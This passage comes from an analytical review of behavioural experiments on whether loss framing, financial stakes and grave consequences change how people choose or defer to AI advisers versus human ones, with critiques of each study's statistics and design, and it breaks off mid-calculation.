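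Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment directly, but newer studies suggest that people don't usually start out preferring human help. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, gave 800 participants, mostly students at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, a choice between two charitable donations, one that would buy a mosquito net for one child and one that would buy vitamin A supplements for seven children. In the gain frame, participants decided which donation to make, and in the loss frame, they decided which one to "destroy". They could also delegate the decision, to another participant in some groups and to an AI in others. The researchers told participants nothing about how the AI worked or how good it was.

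In both frames, people delegated more often to an AI than to a human. The study measured delegation to humans and to AI in separate groups, which makes it possible to see which rate a frame changes. It is only indirect evidence about the bank customer's situation, because the participants' own pay was never at stake, the researchers carried out the donations for only one participant in ten, and neither charity was objectively the right choice. Participants may have cared less about the AI's ability than about handing off an uncomfortable decision.

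*Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) reports a similar starting preference. In a game where lenders depended on borrowers to repay them, lenders were more willing to delegate their decisions to an algorithm than to a human. However, borrowers were less likely to repay after the lender had delegated, especially to an algorithm, so choosing the algorithm may have cost lenders more. The results of both studies fit Irlenbusch's view that people have no general aversion to AI. People may therefore not always start with a preference for humans that a loss frame could remove.

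### Which differences could explain the conflict?

Bizer and colleagues' students had to pick one of two advisers, whereas people asked to delegate a task can usually keep it instead. A general wish to stay in control can't explain why Bockstedt and Buckman's participants preferred humans in the gain frame, since it would reduce delegation to humans and AIs alike. But it could matter if the threat of a loss makes people want to rely on their own judgement. Those who can keep the task may then delegate less to the human assistant, which would close the gap between human and AI delegation without any increase in use of the AI. Those who must pick an adviser may choose the human as the nearest substitute for deciding themselves. The same motive could produce both results, but only if the gap closed because people delegated less to the human.

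How participants learned about performance could also matter. The Wolfsburg students read two percentages on a screen, so they had little to gain from paying closer attention. If Bockstedt and Buckman's participants had to judge two assistants from their work, closer attention could have made the AI's advantage much clearer. That would explain why a loss frame helped the AI in only one of the experiments, but not why the AI lost 14 points in Wolfsburg.

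The fact that students had earned the money is a less convincing explanation. If losing €3 hurts more after ten minutes of dull work, they should have tried harder to avoid the loss, and the robo-advisor gave them a better chance of avoiding it. Earning the money could push them towards the human only if it made the decision feel more serious or added another motive, such as wanting somebody to blame.

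The sample could explain the students' general enthusiasm for the robo-advisor. Business students may be used to the idea that programs invest well, and everyone at the university may be comfortable with odds. Being a student does not explain as easily why the effect of a loss would reverse. Chapman and colleagues found that loss aversion was more common among students than among the US public, so the standard theory predicts that students would move particularly strongly towards the better adviser.

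The wording of the Wolfsburg instructions could explain the difference more simply. The better adviser had the larger number in the gain frame (70% against 60%) but the smaller number in the loss frame (30% against 40%). A student who skimmed the instructions and chose the larger number would have picked the robo-advisor in the gain frame and the human in the loss frame. If 14% of students did this and the frame had no effect on anyone else, 91% would have picked the robo-advisor in the gain frame and 77% in the loss frame, as observed.

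There is some evidence against this. Before choosing, students answered questions about the instructions, including one about the robo-advisor's chance of success or failure. Those who answered correctly had at least noticed what its percentage meant. But no question required them to compare the two advisers, and choosing badly cost only 30 cents on average, so a few careless choices wouldn't be surprising.

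The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to gains and losses. Students in the loss frame earned 10 cents for each correct answer, against 4 cents in the gain frame. They also received a banknote and had to wait while the supervisor went round the room, whereas the others saw only a message on their screens. The researchers reasonably wanted equal final payoffs and a vivid sense of ownership, but the 14-point difference measures the combined effect of the framing, the higher wage, the banknote and the wait.

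Bockstedt and Buckman's evidence is stronger in one respect. Their result recurred across several studies with different tasks and payments, so a quirk in one set of instructions is less likely to explain it. It supports the claim that a loss frame can remove a preference for human help where one exists. The Wolfsburg experiment gives weaker evidence that a loss frame can reduce the use of an AI that most people already prefer. Neither result shows what people do when they can refuse the risk, as the bank customer can.

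### An experiment that could decide between them

A better experiment would first remove the accidental differences between the frames. Everyone could earn €2 at the same rate for the same job. Half could then receive another €3, which they would lose if the investment failed, and the other half could win €3 if it succeeded. Every participant would see both percentages for each adviser, such as "70% success, 30% failure". The extra €3 in the loss frame would be a gift, so the researchers could add a group that earned the full €5 to test whether it matters if the money is given or earned.

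Bizer and colleagues always gave the robo-advisor the better odds, so they couldn't tell whether people were moving towards humans or towards the worse option. Two more versions of the experiment would separate these possibilities, one in which the human has the better odds and one in which both advisers are human. The table shows how a change from the gain frame to the loss frame should affect choices under three explanations.

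| Effect of the loss frame | AI 70%, human 60% | Human 70%, AI 60% | One human 70%, another 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People take more care to choose the better odds | Towards the AI | Towards the human | Towards the 70% human |
| People want a human in charge | Towards the human | Towards the human | No change |
| People misread the odds or choose more randomly | Towards the human | Towards the AI | Towards the 60% human |

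The existing Wolfsburg result fits both the second and third rows. If students also moved towards an AI with a 60% chance when the human had a 70% chance, algorithm aversion would explain little of the result.

To also test Bockstedt and Buckman's result, the researchers would need a task that participants could do themselves. Some participants could delegate it only to a human and others only to an AI, as in Hüholt and Szech's experiment, and the researchers would report both delegation rates in each frame. Half of the participants could read the assistants' success rates, while the rest watched the assistants work. If a loss frame helps because people pay closer attention, the benefit should be larger for those who have to watch. The researchers could also ask some participants to record the scores, and ask everyone how serious the decision feels, to help separate the effect of awareness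 from the effect of seriousness.

The experiment would have to be much larger than the one in Wolfsburg. With 100 students in each frame, Bizer and colleagues had a little under an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one they found. Testing whether that difference changes when the human has the better odds is harder, because it means comparing two differences. An 80% chance of detecting a 14-point change in the difference would require roughly 200 people in each of four groups, and a 7-point change would require about 800 in each.

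## Taking AI advice under the threat of a loss

Many people can't choose their adviser. For example, a bank's AI might recommend that a customer move $6,000 into a fund, and the customer decides only how to respond. The prospect of a loss could make the customer follow the AI more often, or it could make the customer better at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

Suppose an investor follows 60% of an AI's good recommendations and 40% of its bad ones. If the threat of a loss raises those figures to 75% and 55%, the investor relies on the AI more but is no better at spotting its mistakes. If the threat changes them to 70% and 20%, the investor is better at telling good recommendations from bad ones, but follows fewer overall when half of the recommendations are good (45% instead of 50%).

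Simply following the AI more often can improve an investor's results if most of its recommendations are good, but not if only half are.

### Why a loss might make people more careful

People sometimes accept an AI's answer when they could do better themselves, because thinking takes effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express this as a formula. A right answer earns a reward, r, a wrong answer costs a penalty, d, and working out the answer independently takes effort worth c. A rational person accepts the AI's advice when:

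chance that the AI is right ≥ chance that the person is right − c / (r + d)

The last term is the advantage people are willing to give up to avoid the work. It shrinks as the reward and penalty grow, so higher stakes should reduce over-reliance.

We can add loss aversion to the formula. Suppose a person working alone is right 80% of the time, and the work takes effort worth 2 cents. In a gain frame, a right answer earns 10 cents and a wrong one costs nothing. The last term is 2/10, or 20 percentage points, so the person accepts advice from any AI that is right at least 60% of the time. In a loss frame, a right answer earns nothing and a wrong one costs 10 cents. If the person has a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 2.25, the loss counts as 22.5 cents. The last term falls to 2/22.5, or about 9 points, so the AI has to be right at least 71% of the time.

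When λ is 1, the predicted choice is the same in both frames. A loss frame could still reduce over-reliance if possible losses make people concentrate more readily, as the theory of loss attention suggests. Loss aversion and loss attention therefore both predict that people will rely on AI more wisely under the threat of a loss, but neither predicts that they will always rely on it more.

Holstein and colleagues tested the role of effort with bonuses instead of losses. They had 180 participants classify distorted photographs with advice from a real neural network, for up to £1.80. Some participants could earn an extra 6p for solving an image themselves when the network was unsure of its answer. These participants over-relied on the network less and made better decisions than participants with no such bonus. A bonus of 3p for every image worked badly because it encouraged people to solve images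 themselves even when the network was likely to be right.

The formula also assumes that people know how good the AI is. Someone who wrongly believes that an AI is right 95% of the time will accept its advice in either frame, and a bigger penalty won't help.

### Human advice and computer advice

In *Gain-loss separability in human- but not computer-based changes of mind*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2023) let participants change a first decision after receiving advice from a human or a computer. Whether participants faced gains or losses changed how they used the human's advice, but not how they used the computer's. This suggests that the effect of loss aversion depends on whether a person or a machine gives the advice, which is unexpected because loss aversion concerns outcomes.

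If a possible loss simply made people concentrate, it should have affected their use of both kinds of advice. The loss frame may instead have changed something about dealing with another person. But finding a significant effect for human advice and not for computer advice doesn't prove that the two effects differ, since one may have narrowly reached significance and the other narrowly missed it.

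Evans and van Beest (2017) found a similar contrast in *Gain-loss framing effects in dilemmas of trust and reciprocity*, which analysed 7,464 decisions by 359 participants about whether to trust a human or computer partner. In a loss frame, participants trusted their partners more often, but their decisions depended less on how much they could expect to gain or lose by trusting. These changes were stronger with human partners. This gives some support to the idea that a loss frame matters less when people deal with machines, but it is only indirect evidence about advice because the computer was a partner in a game rather than an adviser.

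### Searching with an AI helper

A loss frame made a large difference in an experiment where people worked alongside an AI instead of judging its advice. For *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices with an AI Teammate*, Gurney, Miller and Pynadath (2023) recruited 400 US citizens online and analysed data from 397. Participants received $2, plus a bonus of up to $2 based on their results.

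Participants had to find the best setting of two dials. Each dial had 24 positions, which made 576 combinations, each with a hidden value. Neighbouring combinations had similar values, so the search was like looking for the highest point of a hilly island in thick fog. Some islands had one peak and others had four. Participants set the dials, pressed a button to see the value, and repeated this until they were willing to settle for a setting.

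Everyone completed two searches alone and then two with an AI helper, which took over the right-hand dial. The participant set the left-hand dial and pressed the button, and the helper then chose between its current position and a new one. The helper was a simple search program, unrelated to modern chatbots. Early in a search it made big jumps and often accepted worse values, and it became more cautious as the search went on. Participants knew that an AI would help them but not how it worked.

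In the gain frame, the values were between 0 and 100, and participants tried to collect as many points as possible. In the loss frame, the values were between −100 and 0, and participants tried to lose as few points as possible. Gurney and colleagues also told half of the participants the best value available.

Participants in both frames did less work once the helper joined. Over two searches, those in the gain frame tried about 6 fewer settings than they had alone, while those in the loss frame tried about 20 fewer. The researchers divided each result by the average value on the island and added the two searches together. By this measure, the average participant scored 3.72 alone. With the helper, scores fell by 0.19 in the loss frame but by only 0.03 in the gain frame, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. The gap between these two drops was 0.156 (p = 0.026). (The article describes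 this as "significantly better" scores in the loss frame, but its own figures show a larger fall.)

The gain-frame participants used the helper sensibly, since they saved effort with no clear downside. Those in the loss frame seem to have expected too much of it. Across both frames, participants tried as many distant settings as before, about 13 or 14, but made fewer small adjustments near settings they had already tried, down from about 30 to 17. Gurney and colleagues suggest that participants may have expected the AI to do the fine-tuning. People who stopped early may also have seen only the helper's worst performance, before it became cautious.

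This is weaker evidence of over-reliance than it first appears, because the helper never gave a recommendation that participants could accept or reject. The researchers had to infer over-reliance from a fall in effort. Everyone also searched alone first, and the loss-frame participants tried more settings then, so they may have been more tired and had more effort to cut. Tiredness alone would probably have reduced effort gradually, but the number of settings tried fell by about 5 when the helper arrived, compared with 1 or 2 between the other consecutive searches. Still, the helper's arrival may have given tired people an excuse to stop.

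### Spotting fake reviews

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, measured both over-reliance and under-reliance. In their first experiment, 85 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants gave a first answer, saw an AI's verdict and then gave a final answer. The AI, a simple statistical classifier, correctly classified 86% of reviews in general, but the researchers chose reviews for the experiment so that it was wrong on half of them. They didn't tell participants how accurate it was.

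The researchers told 40 participants that they would receive a fixed $5, and the other 45 that they would receive $5 plus a bonus that would shrink with each mistake. For half of the reviews, the bonus started at $2 and each wrong answer took away $0.80, so three mistakes would wipe it out. For the rest, it started at $1 and each mistake cost only $0.10, so even someone who was always wrong would keep $0.20. In the end, everyone received the same additional $5.

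Haduong and Smith conclude that people used the advice more appropriately when the stakes were high. People who could lose $0.80 under-relied on the AI less than people on fixed pay, switching more often from a wrong answer to the AI's right one (p = 0.008). But they over-relied on it just as much, as they were no better at keeping a right answer when the AI was wrong (p = 0.995). People who could lose $0.10 over-relied on it more, keeping their right answers less often than both the fixed-pay group (p = 0.013) and those who could lose $0.80.

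The effects were also tiny. The researchers measured them with the rank-biserial correlation, which is 0 if two groups have similar results and 1 if every result in one group is higher than every result in the other. For the improvement in switching, the correlation was 0.023, which means a randomly chosen result from the high-stakes group would be better than one from the fixed-pay group about 51.2% of the time, counting ties as half. For the fall in resistance under the smaller threat, it was −0.021.

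With only 85 people, a difference of 0.023 couldn't produce a p-value of 0.008. The tests appear to have treated each person's many decisions as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. When the researchers used one figure per person, they found only weak evidence that correct switching rose, from about 6% to 9%.

The threat of a loss was more clearly associated with how often people changed their minds. Participants with a bonus at stake changed 16.3% of their answers after seeing the AI's verdict, while those on fixed pay changed 11.6%. Final answers were right 49% of the time in the bonus group and 48% in the fixed-pay group, no better than guessing. The AI was wrong half the time, so relying on it more could not be expected to improve accuracy.

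Haduong and Smith then repeated the experiment with 76 other people and highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI's verdict. The larger threat no longer detectably improved switching (p = 0.553), and the smaller one again made people worse at resisting bad advice (p = 0.009). The highlighted words may have made the AI more persuasive. Neither experiment included a group that could earn the same bonus through right answers, so the results can't separate the effect of framing the money as a loss from the effect of the money itself.

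### Admitting ignorance

People under threat of a loss often also have the option of giving no answer. A doctor can order another test, and the bank customer can leave the money in savings until the recommendation makes sense. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this option in five experiments with 3,132 online participants, who each received a base payment of £0.30.

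Participants answered six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the Italian cartoon *Momo*. All of them could decline to answer, and some could also consult a real language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers chose partly because it nearly always got these questions wrong. In the first experiment, with 314 people, participants declined to answer 36% of the questions without the AI and 6% with it. In a repeat with 310 people, which used recorded wrong answers from the same model, they declined 44% without the AI and 3% with it.

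The other three experiments added payments for some participants, who earned $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and neither won nor lost money by saying "I don't know". In Study 2 (812 people), the researchers explained these payments once and asked participants how confident they were in each answer. In Study 3 (843 people), they dropped the confidence questions and repeated the payment rule with every question. In Study 4 (853 people), the AI's answer appeared automatically.

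| | No AI, no money at stake | No AI, $0.10 at stake | AI, no money at stake | AI, $0.10 at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said "I don't know": Study 2 | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Said "I don't know": Study 3 | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Said "I don't know": Study 4 | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| Answered correctly: Study 2 | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Answered correctly: Study 3 | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Answered correctly: Study 4 | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

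The payments restored only a little of people's willingness to say "I don't know". In Study 3, the payments raised it from 2% to 8% among people with the AI and from 32% to 41% among people without it, so the gap between the two groups didn't shrink. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of the payments, but they found no sign of this in any of the three experiments.

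This reluctance to admit ignorance was expensive. In Study 3, participants without the AI gave right answers to 27% of the questions and wrong answers to 32%, so with money at stake they would lose about $0.03 over the six questions. Those with the AI gave right answers to 16% and wrong answers to 76%, for a loss of about $0.36. (Somebody who got all six wrong would owe $0.60, more than the base payment, so some participants may have doubted that the researchers would collect it.)

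People could have behaved this way even if they cared a lot about losing money. When a right answer earns as much as a wrong one costs, answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right is more than λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% with a λ of 1 and 69% with a λ of 2.25. In Study 2, participants who could consult the AI with money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, although only 17% of their answers were right. If we treat these ratings as rough probabilities, even a strongly loss-averse person would have answered most of the questions instead of saying "I don't know".

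It may have been reasonable for participants to believe the AI, because they had no feedback and nobody had told them that the questions were chosen to defeat it. The researchers also tried the questions on three stronger models, which were often right about five of the six. With one of those, saying "I don't know" less often would usually have been sensible. The fall in correct answers is therefore better evidence of harm than the fall in "I don't know" answers. With no money at stake, correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% across the experiments, so some people must have given a wrong answer where they would have given a right one without the AI.

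The payments made people rely less on the AI. In Study 2, participants consulted it on 4.93 of six questions when money was at stake, compared with 5.44 when it wasn't. In Study 3, the figures were 4.53 and 5.27. Participants also answered more questions correctly when money was at stake. In Study 4, they always saw the AI's answer, so the improvement must have come from overriding it more often.

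This improvement could reflect wiser reliance or just lower reliance, because the AI's advice was almost always wrong. A participant who became suspicious of everything the AI said would have improved just as much as one who had learned to spot its errors. Researchers need to include some good advice to tell the two apart.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 participants. The researchers gave people puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong, along with an AI assistant secretly instructed to be either accurate or faulty. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher with the accurate assistant than with no assistant, and 15 points lower with the faulty one. In the third, the researchers added payments and feedback for each puzzle. The accurate assistant increased the benefit of the payments, but the faulty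 one still lowered accuracy, so money and feedback together weren't enough to prevent the harm from bad advice.

Payment also affects reliance on AI differently in different tasks. It reduced how often people consulted the film AI, but Greiner and colleagues found that it increased reliance on a price-estimating algorithm, whether people were paid for their own results or competed in a tournament. People with money at stake may be better at recognising which systems are worth relying on, but the two tasks are too different to show this.

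### Does loss attention explain the results?

The film experiments fit loss attention fairly well. In Studies 3 and 4, the payments didn't raise accuracy among people without the AI, presumably because concentrating can't help people remember a film they have never seen. With the AI, extra attention could have stopped people from copying an answer that contradicted what they remembered. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether participants looked up answers elsewhere, but if looking up answers explained the results, people without the AI should have improved too.

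However, the payments combined a reward with a penalty, so the prospect of winning $0.10 may have caused the entire effect. Loss attention implies that a penalty alone should have a larger effect than an equal reward alone, but none of these experiments compared the two.

Loss attention explains the fake-review experiments less well. Participants spent an average of 69 seconds considering the AI's advice with $0.80 at stake and 63 seconds with $0.10 at stake, but the times varied so much that the difference could easily be due to chance. Loss attention also doesn't explain why people resisted bad advice less often with $0.10 at stake than with no money at stake. If the loss was too small to notice, it should have made no difference. Attention may be limited, and since the same people judged both sets of reviews, they may have saved their effort for the higher-stakes ones and let the AI decide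 the lower-stakes ones.

The dial experiment is the hardest to reconcile with loss attention. When people searched alone, those in the loss frame did try more settings, as the theory predicts. But once the helper arrived, they cut their effort much more than people in the gain frame and did worse as a result. Loss aversion doesn't explain this either, because it makes every small improvement more valuable, which gives people more reason to keep searching.

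A threatened loss may make people want to escape the threat as well as concentrate on it. Someone searching alone can only reduce the loss by working harder, but someone with a helper can stop and hope the helper has done enough. This would also explain why Gurney and colleagues found a strong effect of the frame with a machine and Lin and colleagues didn't, since the people who received computer advice in Lin and colleagues' study still had to make the final decision themselves. This is a guess, because the dial experiment had no group with a human at the second dial and no group that completed all four searches alone, which would have shown how much of the drop was due to tiredness.

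## Grave and catastrophic consequences

In most of the experiments so far, the worst that could happen to participants was a smaller payment. Doctors, judges and soldiers who take advice from an AI face far worse outcomes. Researchers call such decisions "high-stakes", but the phrase covers several situations. More money may be at risk, as when a bank customer invests $60,000 instead of $6,000. A wrong decision may do graver harm to other people, as when a doctor misses a tumour. Or an option may turn out well nearly every time but have a small chance of disaster.

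Loss aversion predicts different reactions to different kinds of grave consequences. When people choose between an AI that succeeds 70% of the time and a human who succeeds 60% of the time, raising the amount at stake from €3 to €300 makes the AI's advantage nearly 60 times as large under prospect theory's 1992 value function, so people should choose the AI more reliably. Graver harm to others should have the same effect on anyone who cares about them, because the AI is less likely to cause it. But if the AI's rare failures are disasters, much worse than the human's common ones, a loss-averse person may have good reason to prefer the human.

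### Six services with identical odds

Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, tested how the seriousness of a decision's consequences affects people's willingness to use an algorithm. In November 2020, 143 students at Ostfalia University each imagined running a business that offered one of six services, and chose whether human experts or an algorithm should provide it. The algorithms were only described, for example as a specialised computer program that evaluates MRI scans. The algorithm always had a 70% chance of success, compared with 60% for the human experts.

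Students received €2 for turning up and another €4 if the service succeeded. A card from a pack of ten decided the result. Seven cards won if the student had chosen the algorithm, and six if they had chosen the humans. Choosing the algorithm was therefore worth an extra 40 cents on average, whatever the service. Before choosing, students rated how serious the consequences of the decision could be, from 0 to 10.

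| Service | Students | Average gravity rating | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating MRI scans | 24 | 9.42 | 54% |
| Driving passengers | 25 | 8.88 | 52% |
| Assessing criminal case files | 22 | 8.68 | 45% |
| Selecting recipes for food boxes | 23 | 7.87 | 61% |
| Matching people on a dating site | 24 | 6.33 | 75% |
| Forecasting the weather | 25 | 5.52 | 76% |

For scans, driving and criminal files together, 50.7% of students chose the algorithm, compared with 70.8% for recipes, dating and weather (p = 0.014). The researchers had predicted the opposite because they expected students to think harder when a mistake could kill or imprison somebody, and so to notice that the algorithm had better odds. They call the result the "tragedy of algorithm aversion" because students were most reluctant to use the algorithm where rejecting it could do the most damage.

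With about 24 students per service, the percentage for any single service could easily be off by 20 points in either direction. The grouped result is more reliable, but the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point gap still runs from 4 to 36 points.

The services also differ in more than gravity. Filiz and colleagues looked for what mattered by dividing the six services into two groups of three in all ten possible ways. Grouping them by gravity gave the clearest difference. Grouping them by the technology's maturity came next (53% against 68%, p = 0.056), while familiarity with the task and the need for human skills such as empathy made little or no difference. But this method can't separate gravity from any other trait that divides the services the same way. Grouping them by moral sensitivity, for example, would put the same three services on each side and give the same p-value, so students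 may have been reacting to the use of algorithms in morally sensitive work rather than to the gravity of the consequences.

Moral concerns are a plausible alternative explanation. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite evidence that people prefer human fund managers to algorithms for decisions with moral undertones. Filiz and colleagues acknowledge that moral concerns may have influenced the students in their study too.

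The gravity ratings are inconclusive. Across all 143 students, each extra point on the scale was associated with a 3.9 percentage point lower chance of choosing the algorithm (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 7.3). But high ratings came disproportionately from students who had read about scans, driving or criminal files, so comparing students who read about the same service but rated it differently would be more informative. The published data should allow this, though the groups are small. The scale is also a little puzzling, since students rated recipes almost as grave as criminal cases. Some may have rated how much success mattered to the imaginary business, or to their own pay.

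It is hard to know why some students chose the human experts. The disasters were imaginary, and 40 cents is a small price for giving the answer that feels right for a patient or a defendant. But if only success rates mattered, even an imaginary patient would do better with the algorithm. Perhaps students assumed that the algorithm's failures would be worse. A success rate of 70% doesn't show whether a failure delays a passenger or kills them, so a student who expected a self-driving car to fail more dangerously than a chauffeur could sensibly have preferred the chauffeur.

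### Changing only the gravity

Other researchers criticised the 2023 experiment for comparing such different services. In *When it really matters*, Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2024) accepted the criticism and ran a new experiment with a single scenario. Between 24 April and 8 May 2024, 150 Ostfalia students imagined they were managers at a large company that needed outside advice on a complex decision. They could follow either an experienced management consultant with a 60% success rate or a specialised computer program with a 70% success rate. Again, the program was only a description. Students earned €1 if a random draw with their chosen adviser's odds succeeded, and nothing otherwise.

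For half of the students, a bad decision would reduce the company's sales and profits very slightly. For the other half, it would reduce them dramatically and threaten the company's survival. Students chose the consultant 17.3% of the time when the consequences were minor and 30.7% of the time when they were grave (p = 0.056).

The result narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 27 percentage points. But the researchers had predicted the direction this time, and a test for a difference only in that direction would give a p-value of about 0.028. If the true difference is 13 points, an experiment would need about 160 students in each group, twice as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

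Filiz and colleagues rely partly on a stronger result among the 99 business students, who may have understood the scenario better. The share of these students who chose the consultant rose from 11.5% to 36.2% (p = 0.008). But subtracting them from the total shows that the share fell among the other 51 students, from 7 out of 23 (30%) to 6 out of 28 (21%). These numbers are too small to show that graver consequences make engineers more likely to choose an algorithm. But the effect in the full sample came entirely from the business students, so the researchers shouldn't treat that group's result as confirmation.

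The new design removes most of the confusion about moral character, but the two versions still differ in more than the potential harm. In the grave version, a good decision would also improve the company's results significantly, so students could gain or lose more for the company. Their own pay was the same in both versions.

Averaging the two experiments, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a shift of about 16 points towards the human (95% confidence interval 6 to 26). This is reasonable evidence that the gravity of the consequences has some effect on how students at one university choose between these kinds of advisers. But 69% of the students in 2024 chose the program even when the company's survival was in doubt.

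### Ratings of trust, and reactions to mistakes

Other researchers have asked people to rate algorithms in short written scenarios (vignettes). Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, report that consumers seem less willing to trust and rely on algorithms for tasks with serious consequences, such as diagnosing a disease. This agrees with the Wolfsburg results but is weaker evidence that people are making a mistake. Filiz and colleagues point out that participants in the vignette research had no pay at stake and no clear sign that the algorithm was the better option.

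The seriousness of the consequences also doesn't explain another result from the same research. The abstract of the journal article by Castelo, Bos and Lehmann describes four online laboratory studies with over 1,400 participants and two field studies with over 56,000. In one experiment, the researchers measured how often people clicked on advertisements for advice. For financial advice, 1.8% clicked when the adviser was human and 1.6% when it was an algorithm. For dating advice, the figures were 2.1% and 0.5%. Bad financial advice can do more harm than bad dating advice, so if people were avoiding algorithms because the consequences were serious, the gap should have been larger for finance.

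Castelo and colleagues attribute the pattern to how subjective a task seems. People expect algorithms to be good at tasks that involve measurable facts and bad at tasks that require intuition. In Wolfsburg, however, 75% of students chose the algorithm for the dating service. They knew it was more likely to succeed, whereas someone looking at an advertisement has to guess whether it is. The gravity of the consequences and the subjectivity of the task may therefore both matter, with subjectivity mattering most when people have little evidence about performance.

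In *To err is human, not algorithmic*, Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021) found no sign that more serious consequences make people harsher on algorithms in particular. They recruited 880 people online and analysed the answers of 709. Participants read about John, who was short of money and whose application for a job or a mortgage was wrongly rejected by either a human or an algorithm. In the mild version, John had to cut spending on food and leisure for a couple of months. In the severe version, he lost his home and had to stay with a friend.

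Participants were harsher towards the algorithm than the human. On a five-point scale, their agreement that the company should stop using the algorithm averaged 3.38, while their agreement that it should fire the human averaged 2.44. Firing somebody is a much harsher step than switching off a program, so this comparison exaggerates participants' leniency towards the human. More severe consequences didn't detectably widen the gap. Severity affected reactions to the human and the algorithm differently only on the question of training the human or improving the algorithm. Participants were less keen on training the human when the harm was severe, but equally keen on improving the algorithm whether or not it was.

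These results conflict less with those of Castelo and colleagues than they seem to, because Renier and colleagues asked people to react to a mistake that had already happened, not to choose between a human and an algorithm. The two versions of the story may also have been too similar. In a pretest with other people, the severe version scored only about half a point higher for severity on a five-point scale. A larger contrast, such as a missed meal versus a death, could have produced a different result.

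### Deference in military simulations

Experiments with military scenarios suggest that many people are not very cautious about AI advice even when lives are at stake. This suggests that grave consequences do not simply put people off AI.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with about 9,000 adults, recruited by survey companies in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They then saw a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers described an algorithm rather than using a real one, and they decided at random whether its recommendation was right. The paper mentions no bonus for accuracy.

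Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with a recommendation. The recommendation often agreed with their first answer, so they deferred in a larger share of the rounds where it disagreed. If it was right half of the time, it would have contradicted them in about half of the rounds, and they could have given way in up to 46% of those.

Whether the advice came from a human or an AI mattered less than how the adviser was described. People followed the human slightly more often when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and the AI slightly more often when the adviser was still in training. The predicted chance of switching after the AI's advice also varied with people's knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20% for those with the least, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most.

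Horowitz and Kahn say, based on earlier research, that people become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise. Every participant in their own experiment identified military aircraft, so it can't show whether people would have been more or less cautious about a lower-stakes task, such as identifying birds.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found even more deference in a simulation of drone warfare. The researchers tested 135 undergraduates for course credit, and then 423 US adults online for $4.50 each. To make the task feel serious, they showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike. They also explained that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so refusing to fire wasn't a safe choice.

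In each of twelve rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each. Every photograph carried a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its own answer, and participants answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. Some of the undergraduates faced a life-sized humanoid robot, while everyone else saw a robot on a screen. None of the robots could analyse the photographs. They disagreed with participants in half of the rounds, whether or not the participants were right.

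| | 135 undergraduates | 423 US adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept their identification when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants deferred to the robot in most disagreements, even though it had told them it could make mistakes. The pictures of children may have had some influence, as participants were less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than the reverse. This made them slightly harder to persuade to kill, but the robot's advice still made their identifications much less accurate.

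Participants had some excuse, since they received no feedback. They could in principle have worked out that the robot was guessing, because an adviser who disagrees half of the time with somebody who does better than chance must be right only half of the time, assuming that their mistakes are unrelated. But twelve rounds were too few. A robot that was right 85% of the time would have disagreed with a typical undergraduate about four times, and hardly anybody could have distinguished that from the six times these robots disagreed.

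Participants may have deferred more because the task was difficult than because its consequences were grave. Undergraduates who changed their answers had rated their initial confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept them. Holbrook and colleagues had no comparison group with a harmless version of the task, such as sorting holiday photographs, or with a human adviser. Their results show that a sense of grave consequences doesn't prevent over-reliance, but not that it causes over-reliance or that people would have resisted the same advice from a human.

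These findings are compatible with those from Wolfsburg. The students there could choose an expert instead of the algorithm, whereas the only alternative for people who disagreed with the robot was a memory they already doubted. Somebody might prefer a doctor to an AI for a serious diagnosis and still follow the AI when no doctor is available. A hospital or an army therefore shouldn't assume that staff who say they distrust AI with grave decisions will question its advice when they receive it.

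Real systems have had similar problems. Horowitz and Kahn describe how failures in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification systems contributed to two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. Established practice had favoured the automated settings.

### When rare failures are disastrous

In all of these experiments, the AI's failures were either common or no worse than a human's. But an AI can succeed more often than a human and still be the more dangerous choice. Suppose an AI recommends an investment that has a 95% chance of gaining $100 and a 5% chance of losing $600. A human adviser recommends one that has an 80% chance of gaining $80 and a 20% chance of losing $20. Their average payoffs are:

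AI: 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 600 = 65

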